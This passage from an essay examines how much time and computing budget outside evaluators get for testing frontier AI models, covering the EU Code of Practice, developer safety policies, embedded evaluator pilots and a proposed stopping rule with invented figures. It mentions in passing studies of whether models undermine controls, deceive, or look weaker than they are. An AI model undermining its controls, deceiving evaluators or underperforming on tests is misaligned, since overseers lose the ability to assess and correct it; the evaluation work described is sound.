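| Engineering support | Enough to find software bugs and refusals that make a model look weaker than it is |
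| Model access | Where appropriate, the model's internal activity, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards |
| Information | Where appropriate, the model's standing instructions, relevant training data and past test results |

The only number in this part of the Code is an example, which describes at least 20 business days, or four weeks, as "appropriate for most systemic risks and model evaluation methods". A new kind of test might need longer, and a company could argue that a familiar one needs less. The Code sets no minimum for tokens, GPU hours or spending.

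A separate rule on elicitation does more to determine the computing budget, because it ties the budget to the threat rather than to what the evaluator would like to spend. Signatories must try at least as hard to bring out a model's abilities as the people who might misuse it could. If the scenario is a criminal group that could spend $10,000 on a cyberattack, an evaluation that stops each attempt at $100 doesn't match that group's effort, even if the evaluation lasts 20 days.

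Outside evaluators must also test the model and get adequate time and resources, with two exceptions. One applies when a company searched early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found none. The company must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The other exception covers a model that is about as safe as an earlier one, or safer. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the old one on lightweight benchmarks, apart from minor gains that don't materially raise the risk. Small token budgets can hide the progress of newer models, so running these benchmarks with a tight token limit could wrongly exempt a model from outside testing. The Code reduces this danger by requiring a safety margin and ruling out the exemption if the company knows of other differences that could materially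 increase the risk.

Companies also have to tell the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules, what resources they gave both teams. If they later change a model materially, for example by letting it use much more computing per task, they must update their report.

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) calls the Code a voluntary tool for complying with the AI Act, which is binding. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), companies can show in other ways that they comply. A company that gave its testers eight days would not automatically have broken the law, though it would need a good explanation if it had signed the Code. Even following the Code is not conclusive proof of compliance. The Commission's power to enforce the Act's rules on these models began on 2 August 2026 for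 new models and begins a year later for models already on the market.

The minimum is no shorter for smaller firms, which makes sense because a company's small size doesn't make its model less dangerous. But smaller firms can put less detail in their reports to the AI Office, to the extent that their size requires it, and can ask the Office for support or resources for outside evaluations. Few small firms are likely to need this help. In a statement reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting say they assumed the rules would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

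### The developers' own rules

Developers began writing their own rules before the Code existed. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, counts twelve companies with published safety policies.

The early policies linked testing to growth in effective compute, meaning the computing used for training, adjusted for better algorithms. OpenAI's 2023 framework called for new tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. Anthropic's policy of the same year called for them at every fourfold increase, and in 2024 Google DeepMind aimed to test at every sixfold increase. Under these rules, a hundredfold increase would trigger about six rounds of tests at OpenAI, three at Anthropic and two at Google DeepMind. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also planned to test again after three months of improvements to an existing model. All three companies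 have since revised their policies.

Triggers like these prevent a company from skipping a test, but they don't determine how long it lasts. A company could test after every doubling and still give its staff only two days each time. Similarly, the Code allows lighter tests during development and requires the full resources only for the complete assessment, which must take place at least before the model goes on the market.

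Companies also differ in how much effort they put into each test. The Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares developers on this. It notes that for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic used flexible token limits in its cyber tests and reported "pass@5", the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds, for some tests related to weapons. If a model succeeds in 20 percent of single attempts and the attempts are independent, its pass@5 is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67 percent. A company that reported only single attempts would show a success rate less than a third as high for the same model.

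### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, after the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. News reports of the promises mention no minimum time or computing budget.

According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), two METR staff members and a researcher from another nonprofit at first had only two days on site at OpenAI to investigate the incident. The company invited them back twice, for a total of six days. They had so much material to review that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". The shortage of time probably made them rely more on AI, but with thousands of messages between agents to read, three people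 might have needed its help even with several months.

Anthropic began giving a METR team employee-like access in October, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), and METR will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic is also paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it from the inside. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. That total doesn't determine how long anyone will test a particular model. Anthropic acknowledges that there are no settled standards for evaluators' access, reporting and funding.

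OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in November, and two of them have published how long their projects will last. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months, or 24 person-months, compared with at most 18 person-days on site for the Hugging Face investigation. Apollo will study whether models try to undermine the controls on them during training, testing and OpenAI's own use. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review, starting in early December, of OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception.

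OpenAI will pay for the computing that Transluce uses, and it has promised Apollo "the tools and compute needed to conduct independent testing" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). Neither promise includes an amount. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, but METR's computing and other resources are still subject to agreement. These arrangements let nonprofits run tests they could not otherwise afford, but they leave OpenAI in control of the budget for its own evaluation.

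Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. It can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce also can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the founder of an AI safety group criticises the narrow access and points out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

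Mowshowitz welcomes the projects but considers them weaker than what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. That seems fair, but Transluce plans to publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. Readers will then be able to tell whether Transluce looked for a problem and didn't find it, or had no chance to look.

### Fixed windows and open-ended tests

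A fixed testing window lets a company plan its release and an evaluator plan its staff and spending. It also limits how long testing can delay the release of a useful model. If every company gives the same evaluator 20 days, readers can compare the results more easily than if one gives 5 days and another 50.

A fixed testing window also makes it harder to stop when the results are convenient. Suppose a company repeats a small test and releases the model as soon as it passes once. If a dangerous model has a 30 percent chance of passing each round by luck, and the rounds are independent, it has a 76 percent chance of passing at least one of four (1 − 0.7^4). Similarly, an evaluator who keeps testing until something looks alarming can mistake a safe model for a dangerous one.

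The argument for testing a model until the evaluator has an answer, rather than until a fixed date, is that the deadline is unrelated to how dangerous the model is. If a model's score is still rising on the last day, reporting that it stayed below the danger threshold would be true but misleading. An easy question may also take less than the full testing period. An evaluator who sees a model repeatedly complete a dangerous task on the second day doesn't need another 18 days to show that it can.

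Some questions would take endless testing to answer with certainty. For example, no finite number of conversations can prove that a model will never deceive anyone. An evaluator needs to narrow such a question to one that a test can answer, such as whether the model succeeds on more than 20 percent of a set of attack tasks with a given budget.

### A stopping rule with room to extend

An evaluator can combine the two approaches by fixing the rule for extending a test instead of its exact length. Before anyone sees a result, the evaluator and the developer agree on the danger threshold, the largest budget a likely attacker could afford, and the latest date on which the test can end. The evaluator starts with a small token budget and chooses one of these options after each stage:

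- If the score is clearly above the threshold, stop and report that the model has the ability.
- If the score is clearly below the threshold, has stopped rising and covers the attacker's budget, stop and report that the model stayed below it under those conditions.
- Otherwise, double the budget and continue.
- If the time or money runs out first, report the result as inconclusive.

Here are invented results for two models on 100 attack tasks, with a threshold of 20 percent and an attacker who can afford 8 million tokens per attempt:

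| Tokens per attempt | Model M | Model N |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 4% | 4% |
| 2 million | 6% | 7% |
| 4 million | 7% | 11% |
| 8 million | 7% | 16% |

A fixed test at 8 million tokens would put both models below the threshold. Under the stopping rule, only M has a clear result. Its score didn't rise with the last doubling, and the top of its 95 percent confidence interval is only about 14 percent. N gained 5 points from the last doubling, and the top of its interval is about 25 percent. The evaluator should extend N's test with more tasks as well as more tokens, because 100 tasks are too few to distinguish a score of 16 percent from one of 20 percent.

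Checking the results several times raises the chance of a false conclusion, so each check needs a stricter standard. A simple method is to divide the allowed error by the number of planned checks. With four checks and a total allowance of 5 percent, each check gets 1.25 percent. M's interval then reaches about 16 percent, which is still below the threshold.

With the extra stages, each task uses at most 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 million tokens, less than twice the final budget, even if the evaluator starts again from scratch each time. If unfinished attempts can resume where they stopped, the total is at most 8 million. The evaluator can also limit the calendar time, for example by guaranteeing 20 business days and allowing up to 20 more, so the company knows from the start that it may have to wait up to eight weeks.

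The rule can still mislead if a score levels off because of the test setup, as on HealthBench, so the evaluator should read some failed attempts to see why they failed.

The consequences of an inconclusive result matter as much as the rule itself. A company that can treat the result as a pass benefits from giving evaluators too little time, while one that has to treat the model as possibly dangerous has a reason to give them enough. The Code leans towards caution, since signatories can go ahead only if they determine that the risk is acceptable, with a safety margin that allows for the possibility that the tests failed to bring out the model's full abilities.

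This default will sometimes delay a harmless model. A company can make the delay less disruptive by first releasing the model to a small group of vetted users, a safety measure that Samwald and colleagues suggest, while the evaluator continues testing. If the company refuses the extension, the evaluator should publish the refusal along with the unfinished result.
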